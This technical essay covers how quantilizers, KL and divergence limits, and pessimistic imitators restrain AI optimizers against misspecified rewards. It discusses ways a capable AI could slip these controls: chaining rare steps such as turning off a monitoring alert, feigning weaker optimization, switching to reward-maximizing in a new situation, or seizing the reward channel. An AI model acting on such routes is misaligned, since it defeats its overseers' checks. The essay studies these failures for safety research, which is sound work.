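A quantilizer gives weaker protection against disasters that take several steps. Suppose an engineer has occasion to rent extra servers, copy software onto them and turn off a monitoring alert, and does each about one time in a hundred. If these choices are independent, the engineer does all three about once in a million times. A quantilizer with f = 0.01 that makes each choice separately may do all three every time, provided the detector ranks each one highest. Over n choices, it can make a sequence up to (1/f)ⁿ times as likely as it is for the engineer, which is a million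 times for three choices. The AI can then pursue a very unusual strategy made entirely of things that people sometimes do. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

One remedy is to quantilize whole plans, so that the factor of 1/f applies only once. This requires knowing how likely each complete plan is under the reference, and it allows much less optimization per step. For example, spreading a factor of 100 evenly over 100 decisions would mean rejecting only the lowest-scoring 4.5% of options at each decision.

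### Hidden costs and hidden benefits

The proof requires costs that are never negative. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, examines what happens without this assumption. He splits true performance into an explicit reward U, which the agent sees, and an implicit reward I, which the designers forgot to write down. The agent also gets human demonstrations, whose average implicit reward is at least −k. People may forget to mention a requirement, but they mostly meet it when they do the task themselves.

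If the implicit reward is never positive, the quantilizer's expected performance is at least its average explicit reward minus k/f, and no other kind of policy has a better guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits aren't, either plain maximization or plain imitation has the best guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. For example, if half of people's plans bring a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden loss of 1,000, the average is zero, but the top-scoring tenth might consist entirely of plans with the loss.

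This matters for a concept like human flourishing, because an ordinary policy may bring large benefits that nobody has thought to label. Quantilizers are better suited to a narrow task where the main worry is damage and doing somewhat better than a person is enough.

Carey also shows that rules combining reward and imitation in a weighted sum can have unlimited losses. When plans vary continuously, the reference policy gives any single plan a probability of zero. A planner that always picks the plan with the highest sum therefore makes that plan infinitely more likely than the reference policy does, even if the sum includes a penalty for unusual plans.

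Carey's experiments used three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. The explicit reward in Mountain Car was for being far to the right, and in Hopper, a simulated robot, it was for leaning forward. In a pinball game it was the score, which an agent could raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey approximated quantilization by training a network to imitate only the highest-scoring demonstrations from collections of 380 to 3,835. Ordinary reinforcement learning got a high explicit reward and a low true reward in all three tasks. For example, the Hopper agent leaned forward and fell over.

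The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning every time, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with f = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including Pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee, so the results don't follow the theory closely. The shortfall could be because each quantilizer learned from only a fraction of the demonstrations, or because the networks only approximated the intended distribution. The experiments were small and provide no evidence about very rare disasters.

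### Setting the fraction from the detector's error

Designers can't choose f from Taylor's bound alone, because they don't know the hidden cost. Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, proposes deriving f from evidence about how accurate the detector is on ordinary plans. He calls this approach soft optimization, and wants the AI to optimize harder only as its knowledge of the goal improves.

Taylor had already proved a simple version, which assumes that the score differs from the true value by at most ε on average over plans drawn from the reference. The size of this difference is never negative, so the quantilizer's bound applies to it, and the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average score minus ε/f. A smaller f raises both the average score and the possible error, and the designers can choose the f that makes the guaranteed value highest. If scores under the reference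 follow a standard normal distribution, the choice works out as follows.

| Average error on reference plans | Best fraction | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 1.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.33% | 2.72 |

Gillen's own version describes the detector's uncertainty in more detail, using a probability distribution over possible true values for each plan. The designers need a bound on how surprising the true values are under this distribution, averaged over reference plans. The quantilizer argument then limits the average surprise under any policy that stays within a factor of 1/f of the reference. The AI considers every assignment of values that satisfies this limit and chooses the policy with the best worst case. This policy is often a quantilizer. In some of his toy examples, it also excludes the very highest-ranked plans, whose estimated values are too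 noisy to trust.

Designers could estimate the error on plans they had held back from training, but guaranteed bounds can be much looser than estimates. Gillen cites a bound of about 16% on the error rate of a digit classifier whose estimated rate is 1.8%. A bound nine times too high would make f much larger than necessary, and the AI weaker as a result.

He lists several limits of his method. People can label only outcomes they can evaluate, and a bound measured on those outcomes gives little information about situations absent from them. Optimizing strongly is safe only once there is great confidence about values. Until then, the AI would be less capable, and its developers would be tempted to bypass the restriction. A trained planner might also pretend to optimize less strongly than it does.

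Another problem is that a quantilizer might modify itself into a maximizer or build a new AI that is one. MIRI's answer is that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so is extremely unusual under the reference distribution, which depends on what people ordinarily do. If an engineer would hand the task to an optimizing program one time in 10,000, a quantilizer with f = 0.01 might do so one time in 100. Engineers use optimizing programs much more often than one time in 10,000. Gillen's best guess is to penalize plans that gain far more power than one would expect of a quantilizer, but that requires a good measure of power, which the quantilizer was supposed to make less necessary.

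### Over-optimization curves

Experiments with language models show how true quality changes as a policy moves away from its reference. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. Then they optimized language models against the smaller models and measured how highly the gold model scored their answers.

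With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed two formulas closely:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − bd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

Here a describes the early gain and b the later damage. Best-of-n reaches its highest gold score at d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone when the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to results with n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

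Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the language model could be optimized further before quality fell. More training data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. With a larger language model, quality still peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to over-optimize them. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting either score, and they conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare how strongly different methods optimize. A small but well-aimed change can also alter behaviour greatly while staying within a small KL limit.

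Gao and colleagues' result on KL penalties is even less encouraging. Adding a penalty during reinforcement learning let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but the gold score at that divergence was no better. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it sooner. The researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. It also seems to differ from the later finding by Coste and colleagues that a small KL penalty prevented the decline in quality that remained when they used an ensemble of reward models, though stopping training early might have had the same effect.

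Fresh feedback looks more promising in their analysis. If developers train a new reward model at each of k equal stages, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gain of bd ln k. This assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption.

Over-optimization also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements of the answers stand in for the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. They also tried correcting for length, since making answers longer is an easy way to get better judgements. This changed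 the trade-off between KL divergence and quality, but it didn't stop over-optimization and may have made it worse.

All these curves show average quality, which falls gradually. An average over a few thousand answers is almost no help in detecting a disaster that the policy causes once in 100,000 answers. Gao and colleagues add that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that are.

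### Limiting the states that a policy visits

A language model's KL penalty compares how likely the new policy and the reference policy are to produce the next piece of text. For an agent that acts in the world, small differences in each action can add up to a very different situation. Suppose a robot steps left or right with equal probability every second under the reference policy, and a new policy steps left 60% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.02 nats per step. But after 1,000 steps the robot is on average 200 steps to the left, more than six standard deviations from its average position under the reference policy.

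*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, compares how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. These frequencies are the policy's occupancy. Writing μ for the new policy's occupancy and ν for the reference's, the paper measures the difference with the chi-squared divergence

χ²(μ‖ν) = Σ (μ − ν)²/ν

Squaring makes this much more sensitive than KL divergence to events that are rare under the reference. For a single choice, the table compares three limits, each set at the level a quantilizer with f = 0.01 reaches.

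| Limit | Highest chance of disaster if the reference's chance is 1 in a million | If it is 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| No plan more than 100 times as likely | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Chi-squared divergence of 99 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 3,200 |
| KL divergence of 4.6 nats | 38% | 25% |

Making the reference a thousand times safer therefore does very little for a system with only a KL limit.

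The chi-squared divergence also suits a particular assumption about the detector, which is that its score s and the true value v have a correlation of r over the states that the reference visits. Rescale both so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over those states. Then s = rv + √(1 − r²)e, where e is an error that also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and isn't correlated with v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average of e to at most √χ². Its average true value is therefore at least

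(average score − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r

Suppose the correlation r is 0.9 and scores are normally distributed. For a single choice, a quantilizer with f = 0.2 has a chi-squared divergence of 4 and an average score of 1.40, so its average true value is at least 0.59 standard deviations above the reference's. With f = 0.01, the average score rises to 2.67, but the divergence is 99 and the bound falls to −1.86, so even a correlation of 0.9 guarantees an improvement only under mild optimization.

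Both r and the occupancy are hard to measure. A designer who estimates the correlation from a few thousand ordinary states will probably see none of the rare disasters, so the estimate may be too high. A system can read its action probabilities directly, but it must predict which states it will visit, and an optimizer could exploit errors in those predictions. A state description that omits a variable, such as the toxin in a burrito, can also hide a difference between two policies.

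### Keeping or changing the KL limit

Researchers in 2026 still treat some limit on divergence as standard. Aouad and colleagues call it the consensus recipe for preventing over-optimization, and ask how large the limit should be for a given amount of preference data.

In this model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, so it gives information about roughly 2pM relevant ones and none about the rest. At best, the system can choose the best of those relevant answers, so its average gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). A KL limit of K nats separately caps the gain at σ√(2K). Allowing much more than ln(pM) nats therefore brings no further gain and risks over-optimization.

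The useful limit grows slowly with the amount of data. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, it is about 8.7 nats, and ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 more.

To test the prediction, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on those labels. The best gold score each one reached grew roughly with the square root of ln M. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The results are therefore good evidence that the score grows slowly, but weaker evidence for the square-root formula.

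They also didn't train any language models against these rewards. For each prompt, they drew 8,192 answers from the reference and either picked the highest-scoring one or reweighted the answers by e^(s/β), following the formula for π*. An answer that the reference gives once in a million times would seldom be in the pool, so the experiment couldn't show what a KL-limited policy does with such answers. In theory, a limit of 8.7 nats would allow a policy to produce a one-in-a-million disaster about two-thirds of the time.

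Others would measure distance differently. The information-theoretic reward model of 2025, for example, penalizes distance in a compressed description of the answers. In 2022, Gao and colleagues dropped the KL penalty from most of their experiments because it widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Dropping it is reasonable when people can measure the gold score and stop training at its peak. But when an AGI will carry out a plan only once, nobody can watch the true value fall and then go back to an earlier policy.

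## How a plan can satisfy a KL limit and still be bad

A KL limit of 4.6 nats can let a policy cause a disaster more than a third of the time, even if the reference policy would cause it only one time in a million. Tightening the limit may not help. With some kinds of detector error, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. And if the reference policy is only a model of the people the designers trust, a policy can stay close to the model while doing things those people would never do.

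### Scores with heavy tails

The first problem depends on how quickly very high scores become rare. Let F(t) be the probability that a plan drawn from the reference policy scores above t. The scores are heavy-tailed if F(t) falls more slowly than every exponential, so that e^(at)F(t) grows without limit for every a > 0. They are light-tailed if F(t) falls at least as fast as some exponential. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while financial returns are an example of heavy tails.

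Suppose the scores under the reference policy have a heavy tail and a finite average. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any target M and any limit ε, some policy has an average score above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε. To construct it, they choose a threshold t and raise the total probability of the plans that score above t to c/t, keeping the relative probabilities of those plans the same. They scale down the probabilities of the other plans so that the total is still 1. The plans above the threshold then contribute more than c to the average, since they have total probability c/t and each scores more than t.

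For example, let F(t) = 1/t² for scores above 1, and let c = 10. The KL divergence is then about (10/t) ln(10t), which tends to zero as t grows because the logarithm grows more slowly than t. The average score rises by about 20, since plans above t score 2t on average. If the tail is exponential instead, with F(t) = e^(−t), the same change raises the average by 10, and the KL divergence is nearly 10 nats at every threshold.

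| Threshold t | New probability of scoring above t | KL cost with a 1/t² tail | KL cost with an exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the exponential tail, a policy can gain 10 points with less KL divergence by spreading the increase over all scores, but the divergence is still at least 7.6 nats.

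At a threshold of 10,000, the policy behaves just like the reference 999 times in 1,000 and picks a plan with an enormous score the other time. If that score comes from the detector's error, the policy's average true value may be no higher than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The name suggests more harm than the theorem proves. The paper also proves that if a quantity is light-tailed under the reference, its average can't move far when the KL divergence is close to zero. So if extreme losses of true value are rare enough, such a policy would be useless rather than harmful. It would be harmful if the losses were as heavy-tailed as the scores. In the example, if every plan that scores above t also does damage equal to its score, the average damage is about 20 however small the KL divergence is.

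The result carries over to language models, because writing a token adds it to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. It shows that bad policies exist within the limit, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a KL penalty, the score and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, and true value might grow too. With a hard cap on KL divergence, they think true value would likely end up no higher than the reference policy's. Once the average score is very large, a policy can gain more by making its rare extreme plans more extreme than by improving its ordinary ones.

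The result is much better when the tails are light. Suppose the score is the true value plus an independent error, both are light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. Then the average true value of the best policy rises without limit as developers weaken the KL penalty.

Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for a quantilizer, a planner that picks at random among plans scoring above a threshold. To illustrate, we can compare an error with a 1/t² tail and one that is standard normal, when true value under the reference is also standard normal.

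| Fraction of plans the quantilizer keeps | Average true value with heavy-tailed error | Average true value with normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 2.8 |

The quantilizer's bound on disasters holds in both cases. But with heavy-tailed error, stricter selection makes the average plan worse, because nearly all of the top scores are mistakes.

### Tests on two reward models

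To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

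Sampling 16,000 texts gives almost no information about scores that occur once in a million texts. The researchers therefore also used an automated attack that changes a text token by token to raise its score. The best text it found scored only about 2.2, and its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340 nats. A policy that used this text for 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average score. Favouring the better ordinary answers would raise the average score far more at the same KL divergence.

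This is fairly good evidence that these two models don't have the problem. But the attack couldn't search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, and a light-tailed score suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed. A detector for human flourishing might also behave differently. For example, if its score adds up wellbeing over a whole population, a few plans that create vast populations could have vast scores.

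The independence assumption is also doubtful. Kwa and colleagues describe a detector that scores plans exactly when their true value is above 1 or below −1, and makes normally distributed errors on the mediocre plans in between. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. But if true value is standard normal and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, nearly every plan that scores above 6 is a mediocre one with a large positive error. A planner that selects for very high scores therefore gets plans with a true value of at most about 1.

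They suspect that this kind of dependence explains the over-optimization curves that Gao and colleagues measured. If reward models have light-tailed errors and language models still get worse when optimized against them, the answers with large errors must tend to be worse than average in other ways. In that case, a KL-limited policy can go wrong even without heavy-tailed errors.

### Score ceilings and stricter limits

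The simplest way to avoid heavy tails is to bound the score. If every score lies between 0 and B, a plan chosen with probability 10/t can add at most 10B/t to the average. Bounding the score also caps how much more likely a KL-penalized policy can make any plan, which the penalty alone doesn't do. The best such policy makes each plan e^(s(x)/β)/Z times as likely as the reference does, and Z is at least 1 when scores aren't negative, so this factor can't exceed e^(B/β). With B = 4.6β the cap is about 100, the same as for a quantilizer that keeps the top 1%.

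An experiment in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) fits this formula. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the learned reward, but the trained model's answers won more comparisons against other answers. Lowering the ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. Both changes shrink B/β. The experiment measured ordinary answer quality, so it doesn't test whether a ceiling prevents rare disasters.

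The ceiling has to apply to each plan's score. If designers bound the average score instead, a policy can get almost the maximum from a few extreme plans while keeping the KL divergence, and therefore its penalty, tiny. A ceiling can also introduce an error when true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would treat a large loss and a ruinous one as equally bad if both fell below the lowest permitted reward.

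Another option is to keep the scores and change the divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order q:

D_q(π‖ρ) = (1/(q − 1)) ln Σ ρ(x)(π(x)/ρ(x))^q

The Rényi divergence of order q approaches the KL divergence as q approaches 1. At q = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. As q goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities, and a quantilizer caps this ratio. A higher order therefore penalizes large increases in the probability of rare plans more heavily. In the example with the 1/t² tail, the KL divergence tends to zero as the threshold t grows, but the order-2 divergence stays near 4.6 nats. The order-3 divergence grows from 5.8 nats at t = 100 to 8.1 at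 t = 10,000.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit keeps the average score finite when the tail falls like e^(−t^θ), where θ is between 0 and 1. Such tails are heavy, but they still fall faster than any power law. For a power-law tail, a standard inequality gives a finite bound only if the Rényi order is high enough. The order must be above 2 for a tail of 1/t² and above 11 for a tail of 1/t^1.1, so to choose it, designers would have to know something about errors they can't observe.

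Zhang and colleagues gave language models artificially heavy-tailed rewards and, separately, let them exploit rewards that had been attacked through particular tokens. In both settings, higher-order penalties limited extreme scores and kept the learned reward closer to a gold reward than a KL penalty did.

### When the reference is only an imitation

The second problem arises even if the score is bounded. Designers want to keep an AI's behaviour close to that of a person or group they trust, but they rarely know the exact probability of everything those people might do, so they use a model trained to predict it. In language-model training, this reference is typically a network trained on human text.

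An AI can have a small KL divergence from a model that closely imitates people and still have a large one from the people themselves, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. With an ordinary distance, being close to the model would keep the AI fairly close to the people. Let τ be the trusted policy, ρ the model that imitates it, and π the AI's policy. In the kitchen example, if the model gives nanomachines a 1% chance and the AI copies the model exactly, KL(π‖ρ) is 0 and KL(τ‖ρ) is tiny, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite because the cooks never use nanomachines.

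Training reduces KL(τ‖ρ), which penalizes a model heavily for giving a low probability to something the cooks do, but only slightly for allowing something they never do. This suits prediction, because a predictor with limited data shouldn't rule much out. But an optimizer can search everything the model hasn't ruled out and choose whatever scores highest.

### A cheap switch in a new situation

Cohen and colleagues turn this concern into a theorem about an ideal imitator. The imitator gives every computer program that could generate the trusted people's actions a prior weight, which halves with each extra bit of program length. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes their actions. This method, called Solomonoff induction, is a standard ideal of prediction but cannot be computed exactly.

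The theorem concerns an unprecedented event E, one that has not yet happened in the AI's recorded history, such as the first time an action would send an email to the White House, or the billionth time step. It concludes that once E happens, a policy can achieve nearly the highest possible score with a KL divergence that depends only on the length of a few short descriptions. The proof has five steps.

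1. Take any program that fits the people's behaviour so far. Build a twin that gives the same predictions until E happens, and afterwards predicts that the people will act to maximize the AI's score.
2. The twin needs some extra code to recognize E, state the goal and search for high-scoring actions. If this adds D bits, the twin's prior weight is at least 2^(−D) times the original's.
3. E has never happened, so the original and the twin have made identical predictions. The evidence can't have changed the ratio between their weights.
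4. The same is true of every program and its twin. When E happens, the twins together hold at least 2^(−D) of the total weight, so the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−D) times the probability that the score-maximizing policy gives it.
5. The log-ratio between the two is therefore never more than D bits, or about 0.69D nats, and neither is its average, the KL divergence.

This KL divergence is a total over the rest of the AI's life, however long that is. If the extra code takes 300 bits (an invented figure), switching to score-maximizing behaviour adds at most 208 nats. A limit of 0.05 nats per token allows 500 nats over 10,000 tokens, which is more than enough. The AI can also save its allowance for later, because imitating the reference until E happens adds no KL divergence.

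The argument relies on the behaviour having a short description. A plan to seize control of the reward channel might involve thousands of complicated actions, but "do whatever maximizes reward" describes them all. If people would never do this, the imitator can learn that they haven't done it in familiar situations, but it has much less evidence that they wouldn't do it in a new one.

More training data helps very slowly. As the history grows, it comes to include the simplest events, and those that haven't happened yet take longer to describe. But some of these remain simple, such as reaching a time step that is a large round number. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

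Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, could be a worse measure than KL. A limit of 0.01 would let an AI cause a disaster 1% of the time even if neither the reference nor the people would ever cause it. Under such a limit, only the actions that maximize the score become more likely. A quantilizer does better because it can multiply the twins' probability by at most 1/f over a whole plan, but its guarantee is still relative to the imitator, not the people.

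### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of this effect in a real language model. They used Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, as the reference. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines. A separate classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. An episode ended after 256 tokens.

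Most developers apply a fixed KL penalty per token, but the researchers found this hard to tune. They built a network whose total KL over an episode couldn't exceed a fixed limit, and trained it with limits of 10 and 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing rather than encourage the student. The student then also said nothing, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty exchanges use very few tokens, so many more rewards fit into an episode. The teacher even switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. It used most of its KL budget near the beginning to make silence the pattern of the conversation. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing it added little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher moved in the same direction but couldn't reliably keep the conversation empty.

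The researchers then doubled the episode to 512 tokens without changing the total KL budget. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the allowance per token had halved. The researchers advise developers to watch the total KL divergence rather than the amount per token.

They also had the language model GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts.

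| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral v. agent with 10 nats | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral v. agent with 20 nats | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Agent with 10 nats v. agent with 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

A behaviour within 10 nats of the reference could be one that the reference produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them, as the theory predicts. But this is a guess about the training data, and nobody could run the same agent with a KL limit relative to the real distribution of human conversations for comparison.

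The experiment also doesn't test the premise that behaviour which nearly maximizes reward is simple because it can be described by its goal. Silence earned a high reward, but it was simple for other reasons. A crude reward that happens to favour a simple trick is enough to explain the result. The experiment does support the rest of the argument, in particular that an optimizer can use a small KL budget to push a predictive model into a simple pattern and keep it there.

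### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference. Their remedy comes from an earlier paper. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator designed to underestimate the probability of every action. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. The imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking the person what to do.

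Suppose three models describe how an engineer responds to a fault.

| | Weight | Repair the server | Report the fault | Wipe the logs | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Second model | 30% | 60% | 40% | 0% | – |
| Third model | 20% | 50% | 30% | 20% | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | | 63% | 33% | 4% | 0% |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

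The ordinary imitator assigns a 4% probability to wiping the logs, which an optimizer could increase. The pessimistic imitator assigns it zero probability because two plausible models predict that the engineer would never do it.

If the trusted policy τ is in the set, the KL guarantee returns. Write ν for the pessimistic imitator's probabilities. The proof takes two lines:

ν(x) ≤ τ(x) for every x, because ν(x) is the lowest probability in a set that includes τ(x).

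Therefore KL(π‖ν) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/ν(x)) ≥ Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/τ(x)) = KL(π‖τ).

Any policy within b nats of the imitator is therefore within b nats of the person. A policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator also never takes an action that the person would never take. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

The repair removes only the error that comes from imitation. If a person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a KL-limited optimizer can still amplify that chance. Heavy-tailed scores cause the same trouble whether the reference is perfect or learned.

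### What the guarantee costs

The imitator ranks models by their current weight and counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For the true model to stay in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − δ, α must be smaller than δ times the true model's prior weight. If that prior weight is one in a million and the designers want 99% confidence, α must be below 10⁻⁸. But the designers don't know the true model's prior weight, so they have to guess it.

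A small α keeps many models in the set, so disagreement and requests for help become more common. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of θ_t³ over all time is at most

A(24/w + 12)/α³

where A is the number of possible actions and w is the true model's prior weight. The sum is finite, so the imitator must eventually ask less and less often, though it may never stop. With ten actions and the figures above, however, the bound is about 2 × 10³², which would allow a request at every step for longer than any system will run.

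The imitator can do far better than this bound. In a toy example, it chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, with 531,441 possible models of the human agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help 487 times on average, or at about 4% of the steps where a client needed a recommendation. Clients would leave if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes, and none left.

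In the toy example, one of the models describes the person exactly, which won't be true in real applications. The method also requires far too much computation for a large language model. An ensemble of networks might approximate the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. Their caution seems right, because the proof fails if every network makes the same mistake of allowing something the person would never do.

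Requests for help are a drawback too. They will be most common in new situations, where the person may also be unsure and have little time to answer. An AI that does only what people might do also can't use strategies that nobody would think of. Cohen and colleagues hope for "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe, but admit they have no way to reach the best possible performance.

In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, commenters disagreed about how serious this last drawback is. One argued that the approach works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that if a system can extend past rewards to a new situation, it can probably extend a notion of normal behaviour too. The first commenter thought rewards extend further, because people can approve of a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if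 they wouldn't have taken any of the steps towards it. This is a strong objection to typicality constraints on actions generally, though it assumes that people can recognize a good result when the method is strange.

The same discussion includes a suggestion to apply the KL penalty at several scales, so that a summary of the whole conversation has to look normal as well as each token. Most summaries of the silent lesson would look odd. But if the reference for the summaries comes from the same model, this adds nothing, because the KL divergence between summaries cannot exceed that between the full texts. A summary penalty could help if developers trained a separate model of normal summaries that was better at ruling out strange ones.

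### Pessimism about rewards

Some researchers apply the pessimism to the reward, which is easier to do with current models. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to give cautious scores, then trains a language model against it. The language model needed a KL penalty to perform well with the original reward model, but with the pessimistic one it performed better without the penalty, even though it moved a long way from the reference. This suggests that a model can perform well in ordinary cases without staying close to the reference if the score is good enough, but it is much weaker evidence about rare disasters.

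*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a theoretical design for an agent without a KL limit. The agent's true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior beliefs allow for a reward as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme and, as far as it can tell, a great deal to lose. For example, when L is 1,000 and the agent sees a 1% chance that a scheme will leave it at −L permanently, the scheme's predicted value is about −9, even if it otherwise earns the maximum reward. The agent hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the best value it can predict falls to −1 or below.

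The agent also lets mentors act at random times so that it can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor, at all but a vanishing share of time steps. They also prove a safety result that addresses the same weakness as the theorem about unprecedented events. If an event has a short description and a program can always check whether it has happened, the agent's own optimizing never triggers it before a mentor has. The mentors only need to know a safe action in each situation, not recognize every dangerous one.

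The random interventions take a long time to become rare. In the proof, one starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and later ones last longer. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step, these interventions alone leave a mentor in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, and about 4% around the trillionth. Like the ideal imitator, the agent uses a form of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. Its safety result covers only events that are simple to describe, so a complicated kind of harm could occur for the first time under the agent's control.

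## Does the bad extreme disappear or move?

Most of the constraints discussed so far fail in some way when a planner searches against them. A typical-set test can let one feature drift 31.6 standard deviations from its average, and a KL limit of a few nats leaves room for a rare disaster. These failures suggest that a typicality constraint may only move the bad extreme instead of removing it. This relocation argument has three premises:

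1. The planner still picks the plan with the highest score among those the constraint permits.
2. Some permitted plans score far above their true value.
3. The search is thorough enough to find one of them.

The planner will therefore carry out a badly overrated plan unless some good plan scores even higher. If the measure of unusualness is accurate and more unusual plans tend to score better, the planner will choose a plan as unusual as the limit allows. If the measure has errors, the planner may choose a very unusual plan that is wrongly measured as ordinary.

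Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the same pattern for penalties on particular behaviour. If a planner's best option is X and the designers penalize X, its next choice may be the plan most like X that escapes the penalty. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a real case. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, when the rules changed, it found a nearby strategy that the new rules allowed. But these rule changes were narrow bans, so the example is weaker evidence against typicality constraints.

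### A floor under what the score leaves out

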